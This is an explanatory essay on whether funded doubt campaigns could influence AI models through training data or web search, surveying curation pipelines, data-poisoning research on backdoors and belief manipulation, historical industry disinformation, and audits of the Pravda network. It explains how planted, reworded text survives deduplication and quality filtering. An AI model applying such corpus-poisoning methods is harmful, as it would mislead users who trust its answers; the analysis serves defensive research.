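# Could coordinated doubt campaigns shape what future AI models learn?

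## How web text becomes a model's answer

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. It learns to do this from a corpus, a body of text that can run to trillions of tokens, most of it copied from public web pages. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models, and people ask them questions they once took to a search engine or a doctor.

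A doubt campaign is an organised, funded effort to make a scientific finding look less certain than the evidence warrants. Companies with a stake in such findings have run these campaigns for decades, aiming them at newspapers, regulators and the public. Anyone can publish web text, and models learn from it, so a campaign could target models too. How far could a funded campaign change what future models answer by planting text in their training data, and which defences would stop it?

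### From a web page to the weights

Suppose a manufacturer of a food additive secretly pays for a think tank article arguing that the evidence linking the additive to cancer is weaker than regulators believe. The article is well written and cites real studies.

First, a crawler, a program that follows links and saves copies of pages, has to find the article. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive that gets a new crawl nearly every month. The August 2026 crawl holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, and 0.7 billion of the page addresses were new to the archive (Common Crawl, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). That is a large sample of the web but not all of it, so the crawler may take months to reach the article or never reach it. The crawler also saves only the raw page, without running its scripts. This is enough to capture an ordinary article,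 but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that it misses automatically placed advertisements, because their content loads only when a browser runs the scripts.

The next steps vary, and the leading companies disclose little about them. The Allen Institute for AI has published its whole procedure for a family of models called Olmo 3 (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The institute started with 104 Common Crawl releases, which ran to the end of 2024 and held 252.6 billion documents. Software extracted the readable text and discarded menus and other page elements. Simple rules then removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates cut them to 9.7 billion. Developers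 call this extraction, filtering and deduplication "curation".

To get many copies of its argument past deduplication, a campaign would have to reword it each time. If forty websites reprint the think tank's article under different headers, the near-duplicate step should keep only the most recently crawled copy. Forty articles that make the same argument in different words are not near-duplicates, so all forty can stay.

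The Olmo team then sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics and, within each topic, 20 bands of quality. The quality score came from a small classifier trained to tell forum explanations and chatbot conversations from ordinary web text, and pages that resemble those explanations and conversations score higher. In the team's worked example, they discard the bottom 40 percent of pages and repeat the top 5 percent seven times. None of these steps checks whether a page is true or who paid for it. A clear, explanatory article from a think tank may well score high and be repeated, while a crude page with the same message is discarded. Graf and colleagues have measured how often one kind of planted text survives this process. Developers can also filter out material from a campaign they know about. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering out the domains of a Russian propaganda network, and its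 developers knew of no earlier model whose makers had filtered for state propaganda.

Common Crawl pages supplied 76.1 percent of the final Olmo 3 training mix of about 5.9 trillion tokens. Another 13.6 percent came from academic PDFs, which the institute gathered with its own crawler, so a journal paper can enter the training data without being in Common Crawl.

Pretraining comes next and is by far the largest stage of training. The training program feeds the corpus to the model in batches. After each batch, it adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the model, to make the tokens that actually came next a little more probable. Training on the article makes "inconclusive" very slightly more likely after words such as "the evidence linking the additive to cancer is", but it does not store the article as a separate document, and other documents push the same weights in other directions.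 For the larger Olmo 3 model, pretraining and the two shorter stages that followed took about 47 days. One of the shorter stages focused on mathematics, code and question answering, but 22.5 percent of its text still came from high-scoring Common Crawl pages.

Post-training turns the resulting text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then by rewarding good responses. This data is harder for outsiders to influence. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies often check it by hand, which nobody can do for a pretraining corpus. Text planted on the web therefore enters mainly through pretraining, and its effect has to survive post-training. If it does, someone who later asks whether the additive causes cancer gets a slightly more doubtful answer, with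 no link to the think tank.

### The shorter route

The same article can reach the same person without any training. Many assistants can search the web when they receive a question, add the text of the pages they find to the model's input, and use it to write an answer. This process, called retrieval, does not change the model's weights.

Through retrieval, a page can appear in an answer as soon as a search engine has indexed it. A model's weights lag behind the web by months. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), published in April, describes a model trained on Common Crawl data up to the previous October, and Olmo 3's web text was about a year old when its paper appeared. Assistants therefore depend heavily on search for recent events. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that error rates on fresh news questions rose by 31 to 46 percentage points when search was switched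 off.

In principle, a bad source in retrieval is also easy to undo. The operator drops the think tank's site from the search results, and the next answer no longer draws on it. But finding every copy of the claim is hard. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages and marked those that supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist of known propaganda domains missed most of the marked results because mainstream sites carried the same narratives. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) tested only questions that models had already answered correctly from their weights, and found that misleading retrieved text could still override the right answer.

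A model's weights contain no list of sources, so developers can't simply delete a bad one. Graf and colleagues warn that repairing a poisoned model may mean training it again from scratch. Training the model further on true statements takes less computing, and *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested how well that works. The researchers taught a model false capital cities, corrected it, and then had it play a game in which a fixed rule picks a capital from eight cards using the model's yes-or-no answers. Where the false statements had replaced the true ones in training, the corrected model preferred the right capital in at least 96 percent of direct comparisons, but its answers in the game led to the right card only 10.8 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The answers of a model that had the same extra training but had never seen the false statements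 led to the right card 88.4 percent of the time.

A doubt campaign probably wouldn't cause that failure, because it can add text to the web but can't remove the other side's. When Tian and Rizoiu put the false statements alongside the true ones, the corrected model still picked the right card 82.7 percent of the time.

### Why reports confuse the two

The best-known story about "poisoned" chatbots concerns the Pravda network, some 150 websites that republish Russian state propaganda. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), a report for the ratings company NewsGuard, first describes an attack on the chatbots' "retrieved data". Later, in the AI Incident Database's copy of the full report (2025), it refers to "saturating AI training data". Journalists and analysts took up the second phrase. Meduza's *Russian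 disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data in its headline, though its body includes NewsGuard's sentence about retrieved data. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* also describes the network's articles as entering the chatbots' training data.

NewsGuard's own evidence points to retrieval. Seven of the ten chatbots it tested cited specific Pravda articles as sources, and one of those articles was dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before the report came out. No developer could have crawled, curated and trained on it in that time.

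Training and retrieval are easy to confuse because one web page can feed both a training corpus and a search index, and the user sees much the same answer either way. The terminology adds to the confusion. Danet (2025), in *LLM Grooming*, uses the title phrase for the contamination of training data and also, in a broader sense, for the exploitation of retrieval.

Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by treating evidence about search as evidence about training. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), an audit in Harvard's Misinformation Review, put 13 prompts to four chatbots and found that only 5 percent of 416 answers repeated the false claims. It attributed the repetition to data voids, questions on which so little reliable text exists that a search turns up mainly poor sources. This is a persuasive account of retrieval, but we can learn very little from it about how the network's millions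 of articles have affected any model's weights. That would require testing models with search switched off and, ideally, comparing models trained with and without those articles.

### Backdoors and beliefs

Data poisoning means adding text to training data to change how the resulting model behaves. Researchers distinguish two forms, and Zhang and colleagues built examples of both.

To create a backdoor, the researchers planted invented chats in which the user's message contained a trigger, a particular string of characters, and the assistant replied with gibberish. The finished model behaved normally until a question contained the trigger, then produced gibberish. To manipulate beliefs, they planted chats without a trigger. Some always favoured HP printers over Epson printers, and others always favoured the wrong answer to a factual comparison. When asked whether Texas is larger than California,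 a model poisoned this way answered that Texas was slightly smaller and gave invented figures in square miles as support.

A backdoor works only when a prompt contains its trigger, so a saboteur who knows the trigger can use it, but it is useless for reaching strangers who ask ordinary questions in their own words. A doubt campaign would need belief manipulation instead, so results about backdoors, including the widely quoted findings on how few documents they require, do not automatically apply to such a campaign.

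### What the sponsor is paying for

An atlas can disprove a false claim about Texas, but doubt campaigns seldom need a falsehood that is so easy to check. The additive's manufacturer can succeed if the assistant replies that studies have reached mixed conclusions and more research is needed, instead of saying that the additive raises the risk of cancer. Each sentence of that reply may be defensible, since most large literatures contain some studies that found no effect, but the reply gives those studies too much weight. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. It traces the problem to the honourable journalistic habit of hearing both sides, which works for opinions but not for established facts.

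Audits that count false statements will tend to miss answers that spread doubt. In the Harvard audit, 34 answers cited Pravda sites, and only four used them to support a false claim. Of the other 30, about a third presented the network's material as part of a landscape of "conflicting reports". Those ten or so answers would serve a campaign to create doubt, even though they didn't use the sites to support a false claim.

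Training a model on false claims can have a similar effect. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on Facebook posts that said police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken legal action of some kind against 183 people, but had charged only 24 over deliberately lit fires. The models mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of those 15 answers gave the figure 183, so a check that searched for that number would have missed the other eight.

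A campaign would start at a disadvantage. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested how three models respond to users who voice scepticism about science, and none of them shifted towards false balance. One, Meta's Llama, asserted the scientific consensus about three times as strongly. But the study did not test the effect of a corpus in which the consensus appears to have less support, which is a different kind of pressure from a sceptical user.

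### Open questions and manufactured ones

Sometimes "the evidence is mixed" is the correct answer. Smoking is known to cause lung cancer, but whether decades of vaping also cause it is still an open question, if only because few people have vaped for that long. A question is open when researchers who know the evidence disagree about it, or agree that they cannot yet tell. In a manufactured controversy, those researchers largely agree, and the disagreement appears in reports, opinion pieces and reviews that an interested party has paid for.

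Manufactured doubt can be hard to tell from honest doubt. Open questions get settled over time, and companies also fund honest research on those that remain open. A skilled campaign will take a real uncertainty, such as the size of a risk at low doses, and present it as doubt about whether the risk exists.

Developers can remove or down-weight campaign text on settled questions and lose little, but they have to keep dissent on open ones, preferably with a record of who funded it. If a developer filtered out every document that questions a health risk, it would remove the think tank's article but also careful researchers' reservations about vaping, leaving the model more certain than the science. If it instead kept everything and trained the model to give both sides, the model would answer well about vaping, but its answer about the additive would be the one the manufacturer paid for.

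A document's wording does not always reveal whether its caution is honest or paid for, because both kinds use the same phrases. Tonneau and colleagues found that software had trouble even with the easier task of recognising known propaganda narratives. The smaller language models flagged too many documents because they mistook discussion of a claim for endorsement of it. A training-data filter with the same fault would delete documents that rebut the doubt as well as those that spread it.

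## What industry doubt campaigns spent, built and published

Outsiders can sometimes tell which cautious documents a company paid for, because leaks and court orders have opened the company's files. In May 1994, an anonymous source called "Mr. Butts" sent 4,000 pages from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, according to *The Cigarette Papers* (University of California Press). The university's Industry Documents Library now holds 14 million tobacco company documents. From 2017, lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup opened the files of its manufacturer, Monsanto. These records can show how the exposed campaigns worked, but not how many others stayed hidden.

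This history contains three types of campaign. A literature campaign places its claims in journals, preprints, reviews and textbooks, often with hidden authorship or funding. A front-group campaign publishes polished reports, articles and fact sheets through organisations that look independent. A site network publishes a very large number of pages on websites it controls, or posts on other people's pages. The older industries mostly combined literature campaigns with front groups, because the web did not yet exist.

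### Tobacco, 1953 to 1998

By the end of 1953, surveys of smokers and experiments on mice had linked cigarettes to cancer. That December the heads of the large American cigarette companies met in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, which recommended that they sponsor research and present themselves as responsible. On 4 January 1954 the companies ran an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. In it, they told readers that the authorities disagreed about the cause of lung cancer, that nobody had proved that cigarettes were one of the causes, and that the companies were setting up a Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

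In early 1954 a fair-minded reader might have accepted some of this. In 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, but the companies went on calling the question open for decades, with little need to change the wording. A sponsor can turn an honest statement of uncertainty into a manufactured one just by repeating it after the evidence has come in.

The companies renamed the committee the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. According to *Blowing Smoke*, an exhibition by the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, a research centre critical of the industry, the council offered "lucrative employment" to scientists who would cast doubt on the evidence against smoking. Historians usually put its research grants at roughly $300 million over four decades. That sum overstates what the companies spent on misleading papers, because it covers a good deal of competent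 biology with little bearing on whether cigarettes cause cancer. It also leaves out advertising, lobbying and legal costs, so the companies spent more on doubt than the grants alone suggest. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program*, a 1995 *JAMA* study of the leaked files, examined how the companies' lawyers took part in choosing the research projects.

The most famous sentence in the tobacco files comes from a 1969 document that SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* attributes to Brown & Williamson. The anonymous writer suggested adding defensive text about smoking and health to cigarette advertisements, and explained why: "Doubt is our product, since it is the best means of competing" with the facts the public already believed. The writer thought a public controversy would be enough, and did not expect to persuade people that cigarettes were safe. The quotation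 is often credited to the industry at large, as in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007).

It took four decades to expose and stop this campaign. State attorneys general forced the council to close as part of a national settlement in 1998, and in 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had conspired to deceive the public, which they denied. By then they had changed their account of the past. The Stanford historian Robert Proctor told Medical Xpress that the companies now maintained in court that "everyone knew but no one had proof", which blamed smokers for not quitting. Most of the old text also remained published. The British charity Action on Smoking and Health complained in *Trust Us* that nobody in the industry had withdrawn any of its earlier false statements.

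### Papers with hidden sponsors and authors

In 1965 the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade body, agreed to pay Harvard nutrition researchers for a review of diet and heart disease. Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz published the correspondence in 2016 and put the payment at $6,500, or about $50,000 in 2016 dollars. The foundation set the review's objective, supplied articles for the researchers to address and saw drafts. The *New England Journal of Medicine* printed the review in 1967 without mentioning the foundation. According to *In defense of sugar*, a study of the industry's publicity, the review played up the uncertainty of the evidence against sugar and overstated the certainty of the evidence against saturated fat.

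The Sugar Association, the foundation's successor, conceded in 2016 that the foundation should have been more open, but said that journals in the 1960s did not usually ask authors to disclose their funding. Some historians also doubt that there was a sugar conspiracy. David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer argued in *Science* in 2018 that the Harvard researchers already thought fat was the main culprit, and that other food industries were paying for research too. The senior author, Fredrick Stare, had long been close to the industry, and *The sugar industry’s efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* traces undisclosed sugar funding of his work back to 1944. But Johns and Oppenheimer's reading fits the small sum better. The money probably paid for a long statement of a view the researchers already held, published in a leading journal at a time that suited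 the sponsor.

Once exposed, a doubt campaign can be used to cast doubt on something else. *Re-evaluating Cardiovascular Risk*, a review that challenges the link between cholesterol and heart disease, cites this episode as evidence that industry money skewed dietary guidelines and led "directly" to the spread of sugary low-fat foods. The review acknowledges that some historians disagree. Its causal claim goes well beyond the correspondence, and the case against LDL cholesterol now rests on genetic studies and drug trials that don't depend on the 1967 review.

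Monsanto's emails show a company arranging such papers from the inside. In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, which concluded that Roundup and its active ingredient, glyphosate, posed no health risk to humans. None of the three worked for Monsanto. In February 2015 the company was expecting an unfavourable finding from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, and its scientist William Heydens emailed colleagues about papers to counter it. Outside experts could lend their names, he suggested, while Monsanto saved money by doing the writing: "they would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He added that the company had handled the 2000 review that way. Krimsky and Gillam (2018), in *Roundup litigation discovery documents*, reproduce the email along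 with many others. (Carey Gillam is a journalist who then worked for U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns on food and pesticides.)

The science historian Naomi Oreskes and the researcher Alexander Kaurov, writing in Undark (2025), quote a Monsanto employee's hope that the review would become "'the' reference on Roundup and glyphosate safety". They found it among the most cited 0.1 percent of papers on glyphosate. Even after the emails came out in 2017, scientists, officials and Wikipedia editors kept citing it without comment. Oreskes and Kaurov wrote to the journal in July 2025 to ask for a retraction, and Martin van den Berg, one of the journal's chief editors, said theirs was the first complaint he had received. The journal investigated in about a month, and the retraction appeared in late 2025. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting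 revealed in court* (2025) reports that van den Berg objected to the apparent hidden co-writing and to the review's reliance on unpublished Monsanto studies when other studies existed. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, replied that the acknowledgements had disclosed the Monsanto scientists' part by thanking them. Williams's college had investigated in 2017 and found no evidence that he broke its rule against ghostwritten papers.

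Later papers followed a similar pattern, though what happened is more disputed. One was a 2013 review by Larry Kier and David Kirkland in *Critical Reviews in Toxicology*. U.S. Right to Know's *Decades of Deceit* (2017) quotes a July 2012 Monsanto email pricing Kirkland's help at £1,400 a day for less than ten days, or less than £14,000 in total. David Saltmiras, the employee who wrote it, admitted that this would double the cost of the project but thought Kirkland's "value/credibility" worth it. An Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) memo obtained by *Mother Jones* indicates that the agency has known for nearly a decade that Monsanto ghostwrote the review, and that the agency kept relying on it, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' digest *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a “Ghost Writer”* (2026). Kirkland denies the ghostwriting, and told Retraction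 Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) that he and Kier had sole responsibility for the text.

The second paper under investigation is a 2015 cancer review led by Helmut Greim. Saltmiras listed it in an internal summary of his work as one he "ghost wrote". As Bayer points out, he was also a named co-author. Readers could therefore see that Monsanto was involved, but not how much of the review he had written.

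The evidence is harder to dispute for a set of papers published in the same journal in 2016. Monsanto openly paid a consultancy to convene expert panels, which rejected IARC's classification of glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic". The papers' declaration of interests stated that no Monsanto employee had reviewed the manuscripts. Krimsky and Gillam quote emails in which Heydens edited the drafts and told the consultancy what to keep and what it could cut. In 2018 the journal published corrections about undisclosed ties to the company.

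None of this settles whether glyphosate causes cancer. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, want the journal to reverse the retraction. The 66 signatories argue that van den Berg identified no scientific error, that the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, and that regulators with access to all the data reached the same conclusion as the 2000 review. They add that the European Food Safety Authority determined in 2017 that ghostwriting would not have changed its assessment. Their case is strongest where it relies on regulators who examined the original studies, and weaker where it cites the 2015 and 2016 papers as confirmation, because Monsanto staff helped to write or edit those too and Greim is one of the signatories. Ten of the 66 reported jobs, consulting or legal work connected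 with glyphosate.

Scientists also still disagree about whether glyphosate causes cancer. Inland News Today's *Federal scientists flag new cancer concerns with common herbicide* (2026) reports that in November 2026 researchers at the US National Institutes of Health published reviews that found an association between glyphosate-based weedkillers and both blood cancers in people and tumours in laboratory animals. The blogger Health Nerd (2026), in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer*, objected that the reviews contain no new data and that the existing data show little sign of a link. PBS News' *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (2026), published on 5 December, still describes researchers as divided. The glyphosate case is therefore good evidence of how a literature campaign works, but a poor example of doubt about a settled finding.

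Sponsors have also kept opposing text out of the literature, so a campaign's effect on a corpus includes the papers missing from it. *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia* (Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz, 2017) describes an animal study that the sugar foundation funded from 1967. When early results suggested a link between sugar and an enzyme associated with bladder cancer, the foundation ended the project, and nobody published the findings. Monsanto sought the retraction of a published paper, a 2012 study by Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues that reported harm in rats fed Roundup and genetically modified maize. Krimsky and Gillam's documents show Monsanto staff organising letters to demand the retraction while hiding the company's role. The journal's chief editor, who had signed a consulting agreement with Monsanto in 2012 at $400 an hour,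 retracted the paper in 2013 without disclosing the agreement. Many scientists with no tie to Monsanto also thought the study too small for its claims, so it may have deserved much of the criticism.

### Organisations that look independent

In April 1998 Joe Walker of the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, sent colleagues a draft plan to turn Americans against the Kyoto climate treaty. *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (Walker, 1998) lists 13 contributors, including staff of Exxon, Chevron and the Southern Company, an electric utility. Most of the others came from think tanks and advocacy groups such as the Marshall Institute and Frontiers of Freedom. SourceWatch's *Global Climate Science Communications Plan (1998)* notes that the involvement of Candace Crandall, one of the 13, was later disputed.

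The planners had commissioned a survey of 1,100 "informed Americans". Fifty-eight percent said they were more likely to oppose the treaty after being told that some scientists saw too little evidence of long-term, human-caused climate change. The planners concluded that industry had been wrong to argue about cost and concede the science. They defined victory as the point when media coverage showed "balance" and ordinary citizens recognised uncertainties in climate science.

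Much of the plan lists material to publish. The team wanted to recruit and train five scientists who had not been prominent in the climate debate, to add to those already being heard. It wanted to give journalists an information kit containing plain-language fact sheets and peer-reviewed papers that undercut the mainstream view, followed by a "steady stream" of opinion columns and letters to editors signed by scientists. A new Global Climate Science Data Center would run a website, commission a critique of the UN climate panel's research and make grants for advocacy. The center would look like an educational charity with a board of respected scientists, but its first staff would be on loan from companies and trade associations. The team also hoped to work with the National Science Teachers Association on classroom materials.

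Walker's draft budgeted $600,000 for the media programme, excluding paid advertising; $5 million for the data centre over at least two years; and $300,000 for outreach to politicians and schools. The total was $5.9 million, of which the team needed $2 million by November 1998. The planners were still looking for funders, and the draft lists trade associations only as potential funders, so these figures show what the industry's strategists thought such a campaign required, not how much anyone paid. Somebody leaked the plan to *The New York Times* within weeks, and by 27 April a member of Congress was denouncing it on the House floor (Congressional Record, 1998).

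The effort began well before 1998 and continued after the leak. Testimony to the Senate Budget Committee quotes an Exxon strategy from 1988–89 to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science of the greenhouse effect, and a 1991 plan by coal and utility companies to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". A 2024 joint staff report by House and Senate committees, based partly on documents that Congress subpoenaed from oil companies, describes a later shift from denying the science to advertising the companies' climate commitments. ExxonMobil has long denied that it misled the public.

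The largest figures for fossil fuels come from the sociologist Robert Brulle, and people often overstate what they measure. In 2014 he found that 91 organisations that had opposed action on climate change had a combined income of just over $900 million a year between 2003 and 2010. That is their income for every purpose, though some newspapers reported it as the annual cost of climate denial. Many of the organisations worked mainly on taxes, health care or regulation. He could trace $558 million in foundation grants to them over the whole period, not all of it for climate work. In 2020 Brulle and two colleagues estimated that five large oil companies had spent $3.6 billion on corporate promotion between 1986 and 2015. This covers advertising meant to improve a company's reputation, but not lobbying or gifts to think tanks, and many of the advertisements did not dispute climate science. A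 campaign to plant text would need only a small part of either the organisations' income or the companies' advertising spending.

Other industries also used voices that appeared independent. The Sugar Association received a report from the public relations firm Ruder and Finn in 1971. Over the next four years, as *In defense of sugar* recounts, the industry recruited a council of scientific advisers, with Stare as a key member, and published *Sugar in the Diet of Man*, a supposedly independent series of reviews. Stare also founded the American Council on Science and Health, which took money from sugar and other industries. For pesticides, much of the evidence comes from the companies' opponents. Friends of the Earth (2022) describes a network of third-party allies, and reports that foundations which funded ClimateDepot, a site that attacks climate scientists, also funded the Genetic Literacy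 Project, which defends agricultural technology. Shared funders do not prove that anyone directed what either group wrote. This difficulty is common with front groups because a sponsor can pay an organisation that sincerely agrees with it, and only internal records would show whether the money influenced what the organisation wrote.

### Posting through other people

The evidence for site networks in these older campaigns is thin. In the Roundup litigation, the plaintiffs alleged that Monsanto ran a programme called "Let Nothing Go", meant to leave no criticism online unanswered. The law firm Wisner Baum, which represents plaintiffs, quotes a court motion alleging that the company used third parties to employ people with no visible connection to the industry, who then defended Monsanto in comments on news articles and on Facebook. The motion is one side's argument and includes no count of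 comments and no budget.

Before the October 2017 release of *Whitewash*, Gillam's critical book about Monsanto, the company's staff planned to ask "key third parties" to read it and respond online, and to post reviews on Amazon and Goodreads, according to an internal planning document. *The Guardian* reported in 2019 that Monsanto had also paid Google to promote search results critical of Gillam. Bayer replied that the company's activities were meant to ensure a fair and accurate discussion in the face of misinformation. If the report is right, Monsanto was paying to influence what a search engine showed people years before chatbots were widely used. But this was a few reviews and some search placement for one book, and the industry files contain nothing close to the Pravda network's operation, which published millions of articles.

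| Type of campaign | Text it left | Time taken | Cost on record | How outsiders found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | Reviews and journal papers that others cite for decades | About two years from agreement to print for the 1967 sugar review | $6,500 for that review; under £14,000 for one glyphosate co-author | Archives after nearly 50 years; court-released emails after 17 years for the 2000 glyphosate review |
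| Front-group | Reports, fact sheets, opinion columns, school materials | Seven months to the first deadline in the 1998 oil plan; four years for the sugar series | $5.9 million proposed in the oil plan | A leak within weeks for the oil plan; archives decades later for sugar |
| Site network | Comments and customer reviews | Not recorded | Not recorded | Court filings and released company documents |

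### What carries over to training data

A campaign aimed at future models could publish text as these campaigns did and drop much of their other work. Patience would matter more than it did in 1998, when the oil industry's planners were working towards climate talks that November, because a web page can enter any corpus that developers build while it stays online. The 2000 glyphosate review circulated for 17 years before outsiders could read the emails about it, and for eight more before the journal retracted it. The retraction left existing copies and the hundreds of papers that cite the review unchanged.

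Most of the money in the historical record went to things other than writing, and writing has since become cheaper. Borgert and colleagues disclosed that they used AI to assemble their summaries into a rough first draft of their editorial. That is an ordinary use, but the same tool could do the writing that Heydens wanted company staff to do to keep costs down. A respected author's name is still expensive. Monsanto was willing to double a project's cost for one because regulators and journal readers care who wrote a paper. A training program doesn't check credentials, but a well-known author may still get a claim into more documents by attracting citations and news coverage.

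Credible outlets remain useful to campaigns for a similar reason. Campaigns that predate language models would have produced good training data without intending to. The Sugar Research Foundation's journal review is the kind of document that developers such as the Olmo 3 team now collect deliberately, and the plain-language fact sheets in the 1998 plan resemble the explanatory pages that Olmo 3's quality classifier scores highly.

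Lobbying and personal access to journalists are poor ways to influence AI models. The oil planners wanted to brief science writers in the 20 largest media markets, place scientists on talk radio and persuade a television journalist such as John Stossel to make a programme about the treaty. They planned to measure success by opinion polls, radio appearances and the number of members of Congress who had seen their materials. These efforts could affect a model only if they left text behind, such as a transcript or a news story. A sponsor targeting models could measure success more cheaply by asking each new release the same questions and recording the answers, though it would struggle to tell whether its own pages had caused any change.

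Access to the people who decide what gets published is still somewhat useful. In 2015 Monsanto sought help from EPA officials to stop or delay another federal agency's review of glyphosate. Krimsky and Gillam report that the other agency had planned to publish its review that October and still had not done so when they wrote in 2018. A model trained in those years would have had one fewer government document to learn from.

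## Who is already writing for AI systems, and with what result

Seeding means publishing text so that AI systems will take it in, whether or not people read it. The best-documented seeding operations serve governments and are about war and politics. They are still a useful guide to what a doubt campaign about science could do, because a manufacturer could hire the same contractors. Almost all the evidence about their results concerns retrieval rather than what models learned in training.

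### The Pravda network

The Pravda network began in April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Its sites copy and translate material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, at addresses such as NATO.News-Pravda.com and Trump.News-Pravda.com. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced the network to TigerWeb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. In its report, NewsGuard calls the network well funded but gives no budget.

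The usual estimate is that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation, took a sample of the sites, which published 20,273 articles every 48 hours, and scaled that rate up to a year. The group thinks the estimate is probably too low because the sample left out some of the busiest sites.

Few people read the network's sites. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 unique visitors a month, and the network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. Because the network published so much for so few readers, the American Sunlight Project suspected that it was writing for AI systems.

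The evidence for this aim is indirect. NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, telling a meeting there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But Dougan was describing a strategy he favoured, and NewsGuard does not say that he runs the Pravda sites. There are other possible explanations for an automated copying operation with no readers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, the Harvard audit, notes that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and 3.6 million articles would look impressive to a funder.

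### Why two audits of the network disagree

NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated the network's false stories 33 percent of the time. The Harvard audit, done about seven weeks after NewsGuard published, found a rate of 5 percent. People widely cite both figures, usually without the details that explain the difference.

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories. It gave each chatbot three prompts per story: a neutral question, a question that assumed the story was true, and a request designed to produce misinformation, which sometimes included instructions for bypassing the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, about a third repeated the false story, 48 percent debunked it, and 18 percent did neither.

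The Harvard auditors tested four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok) on 13 questions. They adapted five from NewsGuard's report and wrote the other eight, three about broad claims that reputable media had already debunked and five about very specific claims that appeared only in Pravda stories. They asked each chatbot every question eight times, four from Manchester and four from Bern.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the prompts. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed the false story was true or tried to get the chatbot to produce it, and the report gives no separate rate for the neutral third. The choice of chatbots also matters. Gemini supported the false claims in 13.5 percent of its answers in the Harvard audit, while the rate for Copilot and Grok in the Bern study was 3.8 percent, so a different mix of products could easily double or halve the average.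 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including smaller products such as Inflection's Pi and You.com's assistant, and did not publish results for each one.

The two teams also scored answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the story with only "a caveat urging caution", while the Harvard coders counted an answer only if it confirmed the story. Harvard's stricter rule is fairer for most purposes, but NewsGuard's may be more informative for studying a doubt campaign because it also catches hedged answers.

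The audits differ much less on how often chatbots cited the network than on what the chatbots did with its pages. In NewsGuard's test, 56 of the 450 answers linked to Pravda stories, or 12 percent. Without the two chatbots that never cite sources, the rate was 16 percent. In the Harvard audit, it was 8 percent.

Neither audit is large. The 416 Harvard answers come from 52 combinations of chatbot and question, and three of the four chatbots gave nearly the same verdict every time, so the effective sample size is closer to 52. Even so, the Harvard figure is the better guide to what an ordinary person would see after asking a neutral question about a well-covered event, while NewsGuard's is more relevant to someone who already believes the story and asks for details.

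### Data voids

The 34 answers in the Harvard audit that cited Pravda sites all came from narrow questions. Fourteen responded to NewsGuard's prompts and 20 to the auditors' own prompts about topics such as alleged biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. Prompts about broad, widely debunked claims produced no Pravda citations. The auditors concluded that data voids explained the citations better than deliberate "grooming" of the models.

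The data-void explanation is right about the mechanism, but it is contrasted too sharply with grooming. A data void can explain why a chatbot cites a page without showing whether someone published the page in the hope of being cited. The auditors accept that a campaign could target particular voids, but they argue that Pravda does not, because it copies everything regardless of what other media have covered. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025), by a co-author of the NewsGuard report, also presents propaganda as exploiting gaps in online information, so the two sides agree on more than their headlines suggest.

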